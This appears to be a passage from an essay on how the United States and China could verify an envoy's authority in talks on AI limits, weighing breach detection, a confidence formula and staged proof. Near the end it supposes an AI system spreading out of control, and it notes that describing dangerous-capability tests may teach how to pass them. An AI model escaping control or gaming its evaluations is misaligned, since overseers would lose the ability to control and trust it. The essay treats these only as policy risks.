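Many people who work on AI limits would rather put effort into monitoring than into envoys. Anthropic took this position in June 2026, when it wrote that it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A laboratory with that policy would watch what a rival did, so it would not need to know whether the rival's representative had authority. Two governments could in principle restrain themselves this way without signing anything, each matching the reductions it saw in the other's data centres.

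The faster a breach can be detected, the less authority matters. Suppose a genuine cap is worth 1 to the United States, and it loses 1 for every month it keeps to the cap while China does not. If it takes four months to discover a breach, the Americans stand to lose 4 and need to be 80 percent sure of the offer before they act, as in the earlier example. If inspectors can discover a breach within a month, the required confidence falls to 50 percent. At one week it is about 20 percent (0.25 ÷ 1.25), and the researcher's word might almost be enough.

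Neither the two governments nor the companies have announced anything close to weekly detection. The companies in the September accord, for example, are giving their boards four months to review compliance.

Fast detection also helps only with losses that stop when the deal collapses. A laboratory that has postponed a training run can start it the next morning, and it has lost only the time. A government that has suspended an order for chips can renew it, though it may have to wait behind other buyers. Other concessions are permanent:

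- The Americans cannot take back the lowest cap they would accept once the Chinese side has heard it.
- A description of how a laboratory tests for dangerous abilities may also teach the reader how to pass the tests.
- Chips that a government has destroyed are gone, and engineers who left during a long pause may be working for a competitor.
- The location of a secret data centre stays known after the inspectors have gone home.

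Monitoring cannot repair these losses, so anyone about to make such a concession needs good evidence of the other side's authority, even if inspectors could detect a breach quickly. The view that monitoring will make authority unimportant is mostly right for pauses but mostly wrong for disclosures.

Setting up the monitoring can itself provide evidence of authority. Suppose the Americans asked for two inspectors to spend a day reading the power meters at a Chinese data centre of their choice. A researcher with no backing could hardly arrange that, and Beijing would have to show that it could get a company to let the inspectors in. Such a visit would test control much better than a phrase in a speech, because the people who could approve it are close to the people who would have to enforce a cap. But it is also a much larger request. A genuine envoy might be unable to arrange it for months,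 and a company acting alone might be able to let inspectors into a building it owns.

A trial could settle part of this disagreement. Each government could secretly start several training runs of agreed sizes in its own country while the other side's monitors tried to detect them, with no penalty for either side. If the monitors found nearly all the runs within a week, negotiators could reasonably accept weaker proof of authority for reversible steps. If the monitors took three months or missed half the runs, the general's caution would be justified. Someone with authority in each government would first have to approve the trial.

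### How much proof to ask for, and when

The general and the diplomat could both be right at different points in the talks. A sensible rule is for a side to ask for more proof when it would lose more if the envoy had no authority. The confidence required is the harm from a false offer divided by the sum of that harm and the gain from a genuine offer. The percentages below apply this formula to the invented stakes used so far, with a harm of 19 for a concession that nobody can undo.

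| Stage | What a side might do | How sure it should be | Reasonable proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Hear ideas, discuss published research, take a text home | About 5% | Identity confirmed by someone who knows the envoy; a specific statement of whom the envoy does and does not represent |
| Drafting | Reveal a range of acceptable caps, assign officials to the text, postpone a minor announcement | About 50% | One test of control, or a guarantor who has asked the principal directly |
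| Committing, reversibly | Hold back a training run while monitors watch | 20–80%, depending on how fast they would detect a breach | The principal's own confirmation, and the name of the office that will give the order |
| Committing, irreversibly | Disclose secret sites, destroy chips | About 95% | Official endorsement by both principals, full powers for a treaty, and a fresh check within days of the act |

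The third row requires more proof than its lowest percentage justifies. A government that cannot get the other principal to confirm a pause has little reason to expect that principal to let monitors in.

Exploratory talks require hardly any evidence of a mandate, but they do require a proper identity check. The officials in Kabul could have checked the shopkeeper's identity with one photograph. They also paid him while the talks were still exploratory, and money is hard to recover from an impostor. Payments, secrets and bottom lines belong in a later stage, even when the talks are informal.

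At the drafting stage, both sides should also make sure their governments know where the text came from. Hull understood in 1941 that the draft was private, but the ministers in Tokyo did not. The first page of the Singapore text could state, in English and Chinese, who wrote each part and that neither government has approved it. Each team could send the same English and Chinese versions to its capital on the same day. Then, if the Chinese government later asked for a different cap, the Americans would have no reason to think it had broken a promise.

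An envoy can defeat a staged rule by asking for many small things. Ten disclosures that each seem harmless could together reveal how large a cap Washington would accept, and a three-day delay becomes a long pause if the two sides keep renewing it. Each side should keep a running list of what it has given up and apply the formula to the total. When the total reaches the next stage, that side should ask for the proof required at that stage before it gives up anything more.

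The rule also has to allow for emergencies. If an AI system were spreading out of control and a Chinese scientist called with an offer of joint action, the Americans might have hours instead of months. They should immediately take steps they could reverse, such as pausing their own copies of the system, and put the offer to Beijing through the official incident channel within the same hour. Kennedy did something similar in 1962, when he let a reporter keep an unofficial contact open but sent the important terms through the Soviet ambassador.
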